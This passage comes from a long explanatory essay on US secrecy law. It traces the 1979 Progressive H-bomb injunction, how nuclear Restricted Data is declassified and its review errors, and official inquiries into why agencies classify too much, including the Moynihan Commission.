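The magazine had already appealed and now asked for a faster hearing. The Supreme Court refused on July 2 to order one. In the opinion (FindLaw, 1979), the justices said the defendants had given up any right to a faster hearing by proposing a slow schedule and taking 81 days to file their main brief. They did not consider whether the injunction was constitutional.

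By the time a three-judge panel in Chicago heard the appeal in mid-September, the government had also begun to argue that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, according to DeVolpi and colleagues. Whether it does also matters for computer code and model weights.

The panel never ruled, because of a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, and the winner would be the first entry that the Department of Energy classified. He wrote to Senator Charles Percy about the *Progressive* case, included a design of his own, and accused several prominent figures of leaking secrets without being punished. The department classified the letter and obtained a temporary order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. The *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper,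 published the letter on September 16.

The government then dropped its case, saying that Hansen's letter had exposed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1 with a one-word entry and no opinion. *The Progressive* published Morland's article unaltered in its November issue.

Morland and the Argonne scientists both regarded the letter as a convenient excuse for dropping the case. DeVolpi and colleagues thought it let the government avoid a defeat that might have damaged the born-secret rule. These critics opposed the government in the dispute, but its earlier arguments support them. In June it had told Warren that other publications did not matter because only Morland's article was accurate and comprehensive, and Morland considered Hansen's design plainly worse than his own. But Hansen did give a vague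 account of the concept that Warren had most wanted to protect, and after that an injunction against one magazine would have done little to contain it.

### How the lawsuit advertised the secret

Keeping a bomb design secret depends partly on keeping outsiders from knowing which published ideas are correct. To win an injunction, the government had to say that Morland's ideas were substantially correct, and it did so partly in public affidavits. DeVolpi and colleagues complained to Senator John Glenn that nobody could have gotten this confirmation from open sources. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but the *Daily Californian* published it.

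Warren's findings helped confirm the design. He wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs but none correctly described the American type, which implied that Morland had got it right. In fact, parts of Morland's account were wrong. The publicity brought Morland new information, including the Los Alamos report and an anonymous letter with a more accurate diagram, and he printed a page of corrections a month after the article.

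Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory who gave evidence for the magazine, debated this with Bethe in private letters that Morland (2002) later made public in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder argued that the secret had been available since 1976, when a Soviet physicist openly described a closely related idea from fusion energy research and American magazines reported it. He thought any competent foreign team would collect these articles and see the connection. Bethe replied that a reader would have to be very astute to do so. Kidder also told Bethe that the lawsuit had made matters worse, because the whole world now knew that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret, and other governments would conclude that they could find it too.

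Bethe gave the best answer to this criticism on May 14. He conceded that the attention gave other countries a reason to look into hydrogen bombs even if the article never appeared. But he asked whether the government should therefore let anyone publish any major military secret, for fear of drawing attention to it. A government that did so could never enforce secrecy against a determined publisher. Bethe also compared scattered hints in journals to a slow leak and the publication of Morland's article to a "blow-out".

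Kidder agreed that the government should defend information that was both important and still secret, but if it was going to lose in court, it would have done better to let the article appear without comment. Officials must know in advance which situation they are in, however, and the Department of Energy had reason to doubt that the information was still secret. In November 1977, Livermore's classification officer had warned the department that German scientists knew the key idea and that Japanese and Canadian scientists probably did too.

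Kidder believes that Bethe eventually conceded. In a last handwritten note, Bethe told Kidder he was right about two of the published sources. The note is short and doesn't prove much. Kidder's previous letter had made only narrow points about those sources, and in the same note Bethe still disagreed with him about why France had taken so long to build a hydrogen bomb.

### What the case settled

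Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. That precedent is weak, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and this one was preliminary. No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's work secret from the moment it is created.

Warren applied the Act to a writer who had no clearance and no government contract, and he held that its terms were neither vague nor too broad. But he did not say that the government could stop publication merely because information met the definition of Restricted Data. He also found that the article would cause grave harm, and said he would have been justified in granting the injunction even without a statute. The ruling most favorable to the government therefore leaves open how much the born-secret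 rule adds to its power to stop a private publisher.

In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the *Progressive* or *Daily Californian* publications, so there was no criminal trial that might have tested the rule.

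## How nuclear secrets are released

Nuclear information remains classified after an unauthorized disclosure, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The Department of Energy will consider releasing the information if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". Until it is released, people with access must not confirm what has been printed or comment on its accuracy, though officials had done both to win the injunction against the *Progressive*.

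Information legally leaves the Restricted Data category through an official decision to declassify it. Because the category covers everything that fits its definition, how much stays secret depends heavily on how officials make these decisions.

### From proposal to release

Anyone may write to the Department of Energy and propose that it release a piece of information. The letter must describe the information and may give reasons. This is harder for outsiders, who have to describe something they are not supposed to know. People with access to nuclear secrets must send their letters by secure means. The department also looks for information it could release. It reviews its classification guides at least once every five years, and when someone appeals its refusal to release part of a document, it must consider whether to declassify the withheld information.

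Officials then apply the Atomic Energy Act's "undue risk" test, using seven considerations listed in the regulation. Four concern harm: whether publication would endanger American weapons, help other countries develop a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Two concern benefits, to the public and to government programs. The last is whether the information is already so widely known that keeping it secret would make the classification system less credible. The regulation does not specify how much weight each consideration should get.

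As with ordinary secrets, officials may not keep nuclear information secret to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The Atomic Energy Commission appears to have kept information secret for such reasons in 1947 and 1948. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, Commission officials ordered that documents on wartime radiation experiments on people stay classified, citing public relations and possible lawsuits.

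The head of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to release nuclear information. If the information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must agree. If the two departments disagree, the president decides, under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The law sets no deadline for settling these disputes, and few would be worth a president's time, so a refusal by either department probably keeps most of the disputed information secret.

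A document that contains a declassified fact must still be reviewed before release, because it may contain other secrets. The department first changes its guides, and trained reviewers then use them to check each document. According to Quist, release normally requires two reviews.

The regulation sets no deadline for answering a proposal, but when someone with access challenges a classification, their agency must respond within 60 days. If they have no answer after 180 days, they can appeal to the Department of Energy. The government-wide appeals panel, which can overrule agencies on ordinary secrets, has no authority over nuclear ones.

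### How much the 1954 test changed

The 1946 test required a finding that releasing an item would do no harm. The Commission's second director of classification found it hard to conclude this about any item, since almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The five commissioners also had to approve each declassification.

In practice the Commission read the test more loosely. By 1950 it kept weapons information secret and left basic science unclassified unless it related directly to weapons. For most of what remained, it asked whether release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. The wording of the 1946 law does not obviously permit this kind of balancing. The Department of Energy later said that all basic nuclear science was open by 1953, a year before Congress relaxed the law.

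The large releases of reactor technology began within a year of the looser 1954 test for declassification, but the new wording was probably not the only cause. Congress also wanted private companies to build reactors, and President Eisenhower had promised to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries.

### Formerly Restricted Data

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. "Formerly" means only that officials have moved the information out of the Restricted Data category.

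The category exists because the armed forces need to know how to use nuclear weapons but mostly do not need to know how to build them. In 1948 the Commission began sharing some information about use with military personnel who had only military clearances, and the 1954 Act made a similar arrangement permanent. To place information in the category, the Energy and Defense Departments must jointly find that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that the controls on ordinary defense secrets can protect it adequately. The locations of particular deployed weapons could qualify, for example. The government still cannot give information in this category to another country without a special agreement.

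The Energy and Defense departments can publish Formerly Restricted Data only if they agree that doing so would not pose an "unreasonable risk". Energy Department lawyers concluded in 1996 that this phrase means the same as "undue risk". Quist is not convinced, and suggests that Congress may have intended an easier test for information that it wanted officials to treat like defense secrets.

Since 2013 the Act has also allowed the two departments to return weapon design information to the Restricted Data category if, among other conditions, the original reason for moving it out has weakened or no longer applies.

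### Why nuclear secrets do not expire

Under the ordinary system, officials must set an end date when they classify something, but nuclear information has none. The regulation states that it is "never automatically declassified", even when it appears in the same document as ordinary secrets whose classification has expired.

The legal reason is that the president's order on classification does not govern information that Congress made secret by statute. The Act requires someone to determine that publication would be safe enough, however much time has passed. The practical reason is that an old war plan usually loses its value, but a 1950s bomb design would still work. A country trying to build its first weapon might prefer an older, simpler design.

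That argument is much weaker for other nuclear information, such as where the army kept its warheads in 1960. The rule against expiry covers both, so old deployment records stay secret until somebody reviews them.

Congress reinforced the rule in 1996. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* required the Secretary of Energy to have the department's documents checked for Restricted Data before release, even those marked only as ordinary secrets.

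### The Tolman Committee

Planning for releases began in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee had seven members, all scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. It sent Groves its first report on November 17.

The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could strengthen the country in the long run. It accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would leave the country disastrously weak in perhaps twenty. It therefore sorted information into three groups:

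- basic science with little direct bearing on weapons, for immediate release;
- science and technology with both peaceful and military value, for release at a time that depended on how likely war seemed;
- information of immediate military use, such as the number of bombs, to be held until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

The members also decided that being unable to keep information secret was not by itself a proper reason to release it. They did accept as reasons that people outside the project already largely knew the information or that others could easily work it out.

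President Truman approved the policy, and a guide based on it followed in March 1946. At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide did not list as open. Several scientists protested that the guide was supposed to inform a reviewer's judgment, not replace it, and by late July the Army had agreed. Reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of the year.

Checking every document was slow, so in 1948 the Commission began listing areas of research that were unlikely to produce secrets and letting laboratory directors release reports in those areas themselves. In 1949 more than half of the technical papers its laboratories published came out this way, without formal declassification review. This probably did more for ordinary scientific work than faster reviews could have, because most researchers in the listed areas no longer had to wait for permission.

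### Civilian reactors, 1946 to 1959

Civilian reactor technology is an example of secret nuclear information that was later released. It became Restricted Data in August 1946 and remained so under the 1954 Act. In October 1954, American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell in England and agreed on what to declassify.

The Commission began releasing the information in April 1955 and issued a new guide in July. In August, American scientists presented much of the newly released material at a United Nations conference in Geneva. On December 5, 1956, the Commission opened nearly all information about reactors that were neither military nor used to make weapons material, under another guide. It released some technology from military reactor programs in February 1957. By 1959, according to the Department of Energy, all information on civilian nuclear power was open, 13 years after Congress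 had made it secret.

Those releases carried a risk. By January 1960 the Commission had declassified nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium so that companies could use it for power reactors. Quist points out that the same technology can separate plutonium for bombs, and he counts the declassification of used reactor fuel processing among the most significant in the nuclear field. Congress had put materials, energy and weapons in one category because they overlap, so releasing information about one could still reveal information about another.

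### Fast reviews and their mistakes

Once a guide changed, somebody still had to go through the documents. Three of the largest reviews went as follows, according to Quist:

| Period | Documents reviewed | Declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 30,773 | 10,916 | 35% |
| 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 | 49% |
| 1971–78 | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | 52% |

The 1970s review, a response to the Pentagon Papers controversy, was far larger and faster than the earlier ones. The Commission dropped its usual second check. Most reviewers were technical experts without training in classification, and some judged documents outside their own fields. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, roughly 470 per person per day.

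In May 1978 a man without a clearance found a report containing significant weapon design secrets in the open section of the Los Alamos library. Reviewers had declassified it by mistake during this program. The Department of Energy rechecked about 2,000 declassified weapons reports and reclassified about 100 of them. It missed at least one, which the same man found a year later during the *Progressive* case.

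Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. The department estimated 1 to 3 percent for the whole program, which would be roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents. In 1979 the department decided to protect everything the program had declassified as if it were still secret until someone had reviewed it again, which put more than a million correctly released documents back under protection.

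### The Openness Initiative and "higher fences"

On December 7, 1993, after the Cold War, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary launched the Openness Initiative with what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. More releases followed in 1994, 1996 and 1997. Large document reviews under way grew from two in 1994 to 20 in February 1997. Quist accepts that the releases may have been the largest by volume, but considers the government's 1945 account of the bomb project more valuable to a country seeking weapons.

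The initiative also led the department to question what it was protecting. In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences committee advised it to strictly guard a few sharply defined areas and reduce or end secrecy around the rest. The committee wanted those who argued for classification to bear the burden of proof.

The department's own Fundamental Classification Policy Review, which began work in 1995, reached similar conclusions. It was not very independent, since its seven groups, about 50 people in all, each met for only four to six days and mostly revised drafts written by the department's declassification office. Even so, its final report, dated January 1997, recommended abolishing the born-secret rule and having the Secretary of Energy designate what was Restricted Data. It also recommended abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category and moving that information into the ordinary classification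 system.

The group wanted stricter protection, which it called "higher fences", for 137 especially sensitive topics. It reasoned that the government could guard the most dangerous information better if it spent less effort guarding other information. The group also proposed letting officials reclassify information they had already released. Officials may release information more readily if they can correct a mistake, but a reclassified document may already have been copied, so this power offers limited protection.

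The review led the department to declassify many topics. Quist complains that the department declassified some of them without enough further study. Congress did not adopt the larger changes, and both the born-secret definition and the Formerly Restricted Data category remain in the Act.

### The re-review after 1998

A different set of releases caused the reaction. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify historically valuable documents once they were 25 years old. The order did not apply to nuclear secrets, but many documents contained both nuclear secrets and material the order covered. To keep up, some agencies released whole series of files after checking only a sample.

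Reviewers released some nuclear information by mistake. They overlooked clear Restricted Data markings on some documents, while others had only an ordinary classification marking or none. In mid-1998 several senators complained of a "frenzied attempt" to meet the order's deadline. Congress then passed a law, which Clinton signed on October 17, 1998, requiring reviewers to check these records page by page unless the records were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets.

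The Department of Energy also reviewed records that other agencies had already released. In 1999 it examined 948,000 pages and found nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them, or about 1.6 percent. Its audits also stopped agencies from releasing about 22,500 more pages. Later audits covered about 184 million publicly available pages at the National Archives and found 654 documents that agencies had released by mistake.

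That is about one document for every 280,000 pages. The rate in 1999 was far higher, but the two rates are hard to compare because one counts pages and the other counts documents. The department may also have started with the records most likely to contain errors. The figures combine Restricted Data with Formerly Restricted Data, so they do not show how many mistakes would have helped anyone build a bomb.

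The law's main drawback was the extra labor it required. Reviewers who had cleared hundreds of thousands of pages by reading a sample now had to read most of them, which also slowed the release of records that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Quist takes the errors seriously but concludes that reviews of millions of pages will always miss some secrets and that eliminating the risk would usually be very expensive. Quist traces part of the problem to writers who put nuclear secrets in documents that did not need them. A reviewer trained to check reactor reports may not recognize a stray detail about weapon design.

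### The rules in 2026

The current regulation, from December 2018, still requires historical records to be checked for nuclear secrets. It also softens the born-secret rule for new information. When no guide covers new information, the Department of Energy's director of classification has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already makes it secret. If it doesn't, the director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the information. Holders must protect it as Secret in the meantime. The director may classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt.

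This is close to what the 1990s review recommended, at least for people who submit their work. Their work is presumed secret from creation, but only temporarily, and an official then has to justify keeping it secret. However, the department adopted these rules itself and could change them, and the Act still covers "all data".

Two recent developments have left the substance of these rules in place. In December 2025, Congress repealed the 1996 requirement to check Energy Department documents before release and restated it in another part of the U.S. Code. On May 29, 2026, following a presidential order to cut regulation, the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations. The nuclear classification rules would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended them.

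The department withdrew that measure on July 9, before it took effect, because it received adverse comments. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal with the same aim is still pending. If the classification rules lapsed, nuclear information would remain secret under the Act, but the public would lose the regulation's limits on that secrecy, including the deadlines for deciding on new information and the ban on using classification to hide mistakes.

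## Why officials classify too much, and what the inquiries found

The nuclear regulation and the president's order both tell officials to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Yet official inquiries since the 1950s have reported widespread overclassification. They most often explain it by saying that officials can expect trouble if they release something harmful, but not if they keep something harmless secret.

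### The official's choice and the country's interest

A small model shows how this produces too much secrecy. Suppose an official has to decide whether to stamp a document secret. Let p be the chance that releasing the document does harm, B the blame the official would then bear, and k the official's own cost of stamping it, such as time and trouble. The official stamps the document when:

p × B > k

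The country has other things at stake. Let L be the harm to the country if the release goes wrong, and C the cost of secrecy to everyone, including people who could have used the information. Secrecy is worth having only when:

p × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p = 0.001, B = 1,000, k = 0.1, L = 2,000 and C = 10. The official's expected blame is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is more than 0.1, so the official classifies the document. But secrecy prevents an expected harm of only 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 and causes a harm of 10, so the country is worse off by 8.

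This official will classify anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm (k divided by B), but secrecy is in the country's interest only when that chance is above 1 in 200 (C divided by L). Anything in between is classified when it should be open.

The official in the model is honest and knows p, so training officials to judge harm more accurately would not help. Penalizing needless stamping would help, as would making stamping more work, for example by requiring written reasons. With these numbers, k would have to rise fifty-fold, to 5, before the official's threshold for stamping matched the country's preferred one.

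There is good testimony that B, the penalty for releasing too much, is large and that needless classification carries no comparable penalty. The Coolidge Committee (1956), which studied secrecy at the Defense Department, observed that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely did so for over-protecting it. Elizabeth Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that nobody had ever faced serious consequences for wrongly classifying information, although the president's order allows sanctions. Her claim is hard to verify, and she works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns against excessive secrecy.

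Officials may even benefit from stamping a document. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification* (2015) points out that judging harm properly is slow and difficult, so a busy official can save time by classifying. Secrecy also lets officials carry out a controversial policy with less debate. An official who gains in these ways may stamp a document even when p is zero.

### When caution is reasonable

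The usual defense of cautious officials is that nobody can reliably predict what an adversary will do with a fact. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, courts seldom overrule agencies on secrecy partly because they consider predictions of harm "inherently speculative". Officials can also correct needless secrecy by releasing the information later, but they cannot take back a release.

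The model supports this defense in some cases. Suppose the official thinks the harm, if it occurs, is equally likely to be 2,000 or 20,000. The average is 11,000, so the expected harm is 0.001 × 11,000 = 11. That is more than the cost of 10, so the country should now want the document kept secret, even though release would probably do no harm.

Caution therefore makes most sense when the worst case is very bad, as with a bomb design. It cannot explain one of Goitein's examples, the Confidential marking on an American diplomat's 2006 description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia.

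The defense also depends on someone lifting the secrecy later. The Coolidge Committee found that classifying a document was quick and declassifying it tedious, and that hardly anyone had worked on the backlog from the Second World War. If officials rarely review what they have classified, C has to include decades of secrecy, and the case for classifying first and deciding later is much weaker.

### Four inquiries, 1956 to 1994

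Several official groups examined the system during and just after the Cold War. The table draws on the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* and on Goitein's testimony.

| Inquiry | Who ordered it | Finding on overclassification | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolidge Committee, 1956 | Secretary of Defense, to prevent leaks | It had reached "serious proportions" | Pressure from the top; fewer people able to classify as Top Secret; an official in charge of declassification |
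| Wright Commission, 1957 | Congress | It endangered national security | Abolish the Confidential level; let only agency heads make original decisions; punish unauthorized disclosure, including by the press |
| Stilwell Commission, 1985 | Secretary of Defense, after the arrest of Navy members for spying | Decisions to classify received "little scrutiny" | Fewer original classifiers; keep most classified documents no longer than five years |
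| Joint Security Commission, 1994 | Secretary of Defense and CIA director | The system had "grown out of control" | One classification level with two degrees of physical protection; weigh risks against costs |

The Coolidge and Stilwell groups thought the rules were sound and that people applied them badly, while the Joint Security Commission wanted to redesign the system. None of their remedies did much about officials' incentive to overclassify.

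The Coolidge Committee came closest to seeing the problem, but its own proposals treated leaks more harshly than overclassification. It wanted superiors to send overclassified papers back "with displeasure". For leaks it wanted stern discipline, and it would have held commanding officers responsible for security failures in their commands even when nobody could identify the leaker. Under those rules, officers would probably still have classified too much.

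Cutting the number of original classifiers, which three of the four groups recommended, also leaves most of the problem unaddressed, because nearly all markings are derivative. Agencies can take original authority away from many officials without classifying less. In its fiscal 2024 inspections, ISOO found that several officials with this authority at one agency had not used it in over a decade, and that four at another had not used it in nearly 15 years.

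The agreement among the inquiries is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied heavily on insiders and members of the later ones had read the earlier reports. The Coolidge Committee, for example, took three months to reach its conclusions and talked to about fifty people, most of them officials. But the Secretary of Defense had appointed the committee to stop leaks, so it had little reason to exaggerate overclassification.

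### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress ordered a broader inquiry by the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. It was only the second inquiry into government secrecy that Congress had created by statute, after the Wright Commission. Its members included the conservative Republican senator Jesse Helms and the Democratic representative Lee Hamilton, and its March 1997 report was unanimous.

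The commission's mandate, reflected in its full name, was to find ways to protect secrets better and to have fewer of them. It concluded that better protection depended on having fewer secrets. Senator John Kerry helped prompt the inquiry. He had reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing American servicemen and thought that a couple of hundred pages at most still needed to be secret. As its opening chapter explains, the commission mostly left aside patent secrecy orders and export controls, so its findings concern the government's own information more than private work.

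The Moynihan Commission's staff interviewed officials, visited agencies and read classified documents. The commission's *Rethinking Classification* reported that 94 percent of classification actions from 1990 to 1995 were derivative. About three million government and industry employees could mark information as classified, and most had little or no formal training in how to do it. Some did not realize they were classifying anything. Because nobody was likely to trace a marking back to the person who made it, that person had little reason to think hard about it.

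Officials were supposed to ask whether information fell within a subject that the rules allowed them to classify and whether disclosing it would cause damage. In practice, many asked only the first question. Ronald Reagan's order, in force for over a decade until 1995, encouraged this by directing that such information "shall be classified".

One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family visiting day as Confidential because the person who signed it was working under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the commission because of one word. When the staff asked why some briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

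These examples show people classifying from habit, but the commission did not choose them at random, so they are weak evidence of how common the habit was. The commission's evidence on oversight is more systematic. ISOO did not inspect any agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996, and in its whole history it had sent an agency only one formal report of abuse. It had no authority over nuclear secrets, so no independent body was checking the 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification work that fell under the Atomic Energy Act.

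The commission's most original idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* explains that the government publishes ordinary regulations because they control how citizens behave, but when it uses secrecy to control what citizens may know, it does not tell them what it is withholding. Since 1935 the government has published its regulations in the Federal Register, and since 1946 citizens have had a legal procedure for challenging them. Secrecy had developed largely outside those controls, under presidential orders that agency officials mostly drafted in private.

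The comparison suggests remedies. If secrecy is regulation, Congress can limit it by statute, the public can comment on the rules, and officials can be expected to weigh its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

It fits the Atomic Energy Act better than the ordinary system, because the Act can restrict a physicist who has never worked for the government, while the president's order mainly binds officials and contractors. Moynihan wanted to stop making secrecy the starting point, and he gave "born classified" information as an example. But the commission also cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for legislating on classification. A statute will reduce secrecy only if it sets limits.

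**Why agencies hold on to secrets.** Moynihan drew on the German sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that bureaucracies normally work in secret. Agencies compete for money and influence, and secrets help them because they can be traded for another agency's secrets or for a place in a discussion. Agencies also copy their rivals, which spreads secrecy. The Army and the FBI, for instance, kept the Venona project, which decoded Soviet spy messages, from the CIA until 1952.

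Moynihan thought secrecy also made information seem more important. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies had the results before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, which was meant to set off a revolt against Castro. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified, but the planners may have had other reasons for ignoring it.

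This account adds a term to the incentive model, b, for what the official or agency gains from having a secret. The official now stamps a document when p × B + b > k. If b is larger than k, the official will stamp even a document that could not do harm.

It is unclear how often such motives matter. The Coolidge Committee heard allegations that officials used secrecy to hide mistakes but found no instances. The Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about the wartime radiation experiments looks like an example from another agency. But fear and habit are enough to explain the memo about the family day.

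**What it recommended.** The commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification, with these provisions:

- officials could classify information only if they could show a need to protect it, and would have to weigh that need against the public benefit of disclosure;
- the government would publish its classification procedures and take public comment on them;
- secrecy would end after 10 years unless the agency certified that the information still needed protection;
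- secrecy would end after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or a current government activity;
- a National Declassification Center would coordinate and oversee releases across the government.

The commission also wanted to change how individuals made decisions. Original classifiers would have to write a detailed justification, which the CIA and the Energy Department already required without much trouble. Derivative classifiers would have to put their names on what they marked and receive training, and the quality of their classification work would count in their performance reviews. In the model, the written justification raises k, and the other measures add some risk to classifying needlessly.

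Hamilton promised to introduce a bill, according to *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, a report from the press-freedom group RCFP. Moynihan asked Congress to act in testimony that May. Congress never passed the general classification law, so the president still sets the ordinary classification rules.

Some smaller proposals survived. Congress created an advisory Public Interest Declassification Board, which grew out of the commission's work, but had still not appointed its own members to it by August 2004. Barack Obama's 2009 order established a National Declassification Center, but without the authority the commission had in mind. In its later report, *Transforming the Security Classification System*, the board was still urging that agencies be required to share their declassification guidance with the center.

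Training for derivative classifiers is now compulsory too, and those who miss it are supposed to lose the power to classify. Of the agencies whose training ISOO reviewed in fiscal 2024, only one was actively taking that power away from people who had not complied.

### Why the findings kept recurring

The commission's opening chapter gives some reasons earlier reforms had failed. Since the early 1950s, a new president from the other party had nearly always issued a new order on classification, so officials who disliked a rule could wait for the next one. Agencies had not fully carried out Jimmy Carter's declassification rules when Ronald Reagan cut them back. Even willing agencies were slow to adopt new rules. When the commission's staff looked at about 100 documents at the National Security Agency in September 1996, nearly every intelligence report still carried a marking that Bill Clinton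 had abolished the year before.

Most of the people who drafted the orders also came from the agencies that classified information. Richard Neustadt, who had worked on one of the orders, told Congress in 1982 that the agencies contained "no institutional advocates for reform". The Joint Security Commission got the permanent policy board it had asked for, but the board worked by consensus, so an agency could delay or weaken a rule it disliked.

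Secrecy also harms many people slightly, and most of them do not know what they are missing. A leak embarrasses a particular official, but a historian or engineer who never learns that a useful report exists will not complain about it. Inquiries could describe this problem every decade or so and still leave no one inside an agency whose job depended on fixing it.

### How much is overclassified

Critics of secrecy often say that half or more of all classified information need not be secret. The figure of half comes from a House hearing on August 24, 2004, where the chairman, Christopher Shays, asked each witness whether the problem was closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. Carol Haave, the Pentagon official in charge of information security, first said she did not know. When Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50-50?" (The Washington Times, 2004).

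Other estimates vary enormously:

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO's director, 1982 | About 5% of documents clearly did not merit classification | The office's document reviews |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About 90% of classified information would no longer qualify | A proposal for new rules |
| Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Reagan | Only 10% of classification legitimately protected secrets | Apparently personal judgment |
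| ISOO, 1992 | 1.5% of documents should not have been classified; another 1.7% were questionable | A review of nearly 11,000 documents |
| ISOO's director, 1996 | 5% to 10% "at most" | Judgment from experience |
| Carol Haave, 2004 | About 50% | An answer under questioning |

ISOO's estimates were the lowest, and the only ones based on checking documents. They are not necessarily the most accurate, because the estimates measure different things. A document with one secret sentence is properly classified even if its other twenty pages could be public, so the agenda with one secret word would pass such a check. A reviewer may also accept a marking because it follows the classification guide, even when the guide is too strict.

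William Crowell, another witness at the 2004 hearing, estimated that about 80 percent of secrets about intelligence sources and methods were properly classified at first but stayed secret after the source or method was gone. Reviewers will therefore find much more overclassification among old secrets than among new ones.

In a 1995 white paper, the Defense Department's inspector general called the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained how much secret material the department held. The inspector general was a department official, and the Moynihan Commission, which quoted the paper, mentioned no sample supporting this judgment.

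In fiscal 2024, ISOO examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. Most often, the writer had cited "multiple sources" for the classification without listing them. A document with this error may well have needed protection, so the 34 percent figure is not a rate of overclassification. But without the list, a later reader cannot find out which earlier decision made the information secret or check whether it was right.

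Appeals provide a different kind of evidence. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from several agencies and decide by majority vote. The figures below come from FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) and ISCAP's own presentation (2019).

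| Decisions | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,195 documents, from May 1996 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| All decisions from 1996 to fiscal 2015 | Over 2,400 | About 29% | About 46% | About 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

The panel has released more information in most of its cases, usually after an agency had reviewed the document and refused to release more. Its members represent agencies that keep secrets themselves, so they are unlikely to release information carelessly. These decisions are strong evidence that agencies often withhold too much when they judge their own secrets.

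It is poor evidence about classified information as a whole, because appealed documents are not a random sample. A small group of researchers dominates the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), and they tend to ask for old records of historical interest, which are probably easier to release than recent intelligence reports. The sample is also somewhat biased in the other direction, because documents that agencies release willingly never reach the panel. Many of the appealed documents may also have deserved protection when they were new, and a partial release may add only a few lines.

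Overclassification is clearly common, but nobody has shown that it affects half of all classified information. The Moynihan Commission seems too pessimistic in thinking that trying to measure it precisely might be futile. ISOO already draws documents from agencies each year, and a panel like ISCAP could judge a random selection of them line by line. The result would still depend on the panel's judgment, but it would be far better than an answer given under pressure at a hearing.

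### Reforms and reversals since 1995

Clinton's 1995 order barred officials from classifying information when they significantly doubted the need. Agencies were already classifying less by then, and they reported about 3.5 million classification actions that year. George W. Bush removed the rule about doubt in 2003, and by fiscal 2004 the reported total was about 15.6 million. The counts are rough, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq would have produced more secrets under any rule. But in August 2004 William Leonard, then ISOO's director, told Congress that improper classification was also increasing, according to Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004).

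Obama restored the rule about doubt in 2009. Even so, agencies reported nearly 50 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2017, about three times as many as in fiscal 2004. When Goitein testified in 2023, no later figures were public, so outsiders could no longer track even this crude measure.

The Biden administration began another attempt in June 2022, when National Security Council staff sent agencies a memorandum on overhauling how they create and manage classified information. ISOO was still supporting that work in 2024, but no new order followed. In August 2025 the office told President Trump that the system had operated "largely unchanged for over seventy years" and asked for new investment in it. The next month ISOO issued a notice on how to apply Obama's order, which remained in force in 2026.

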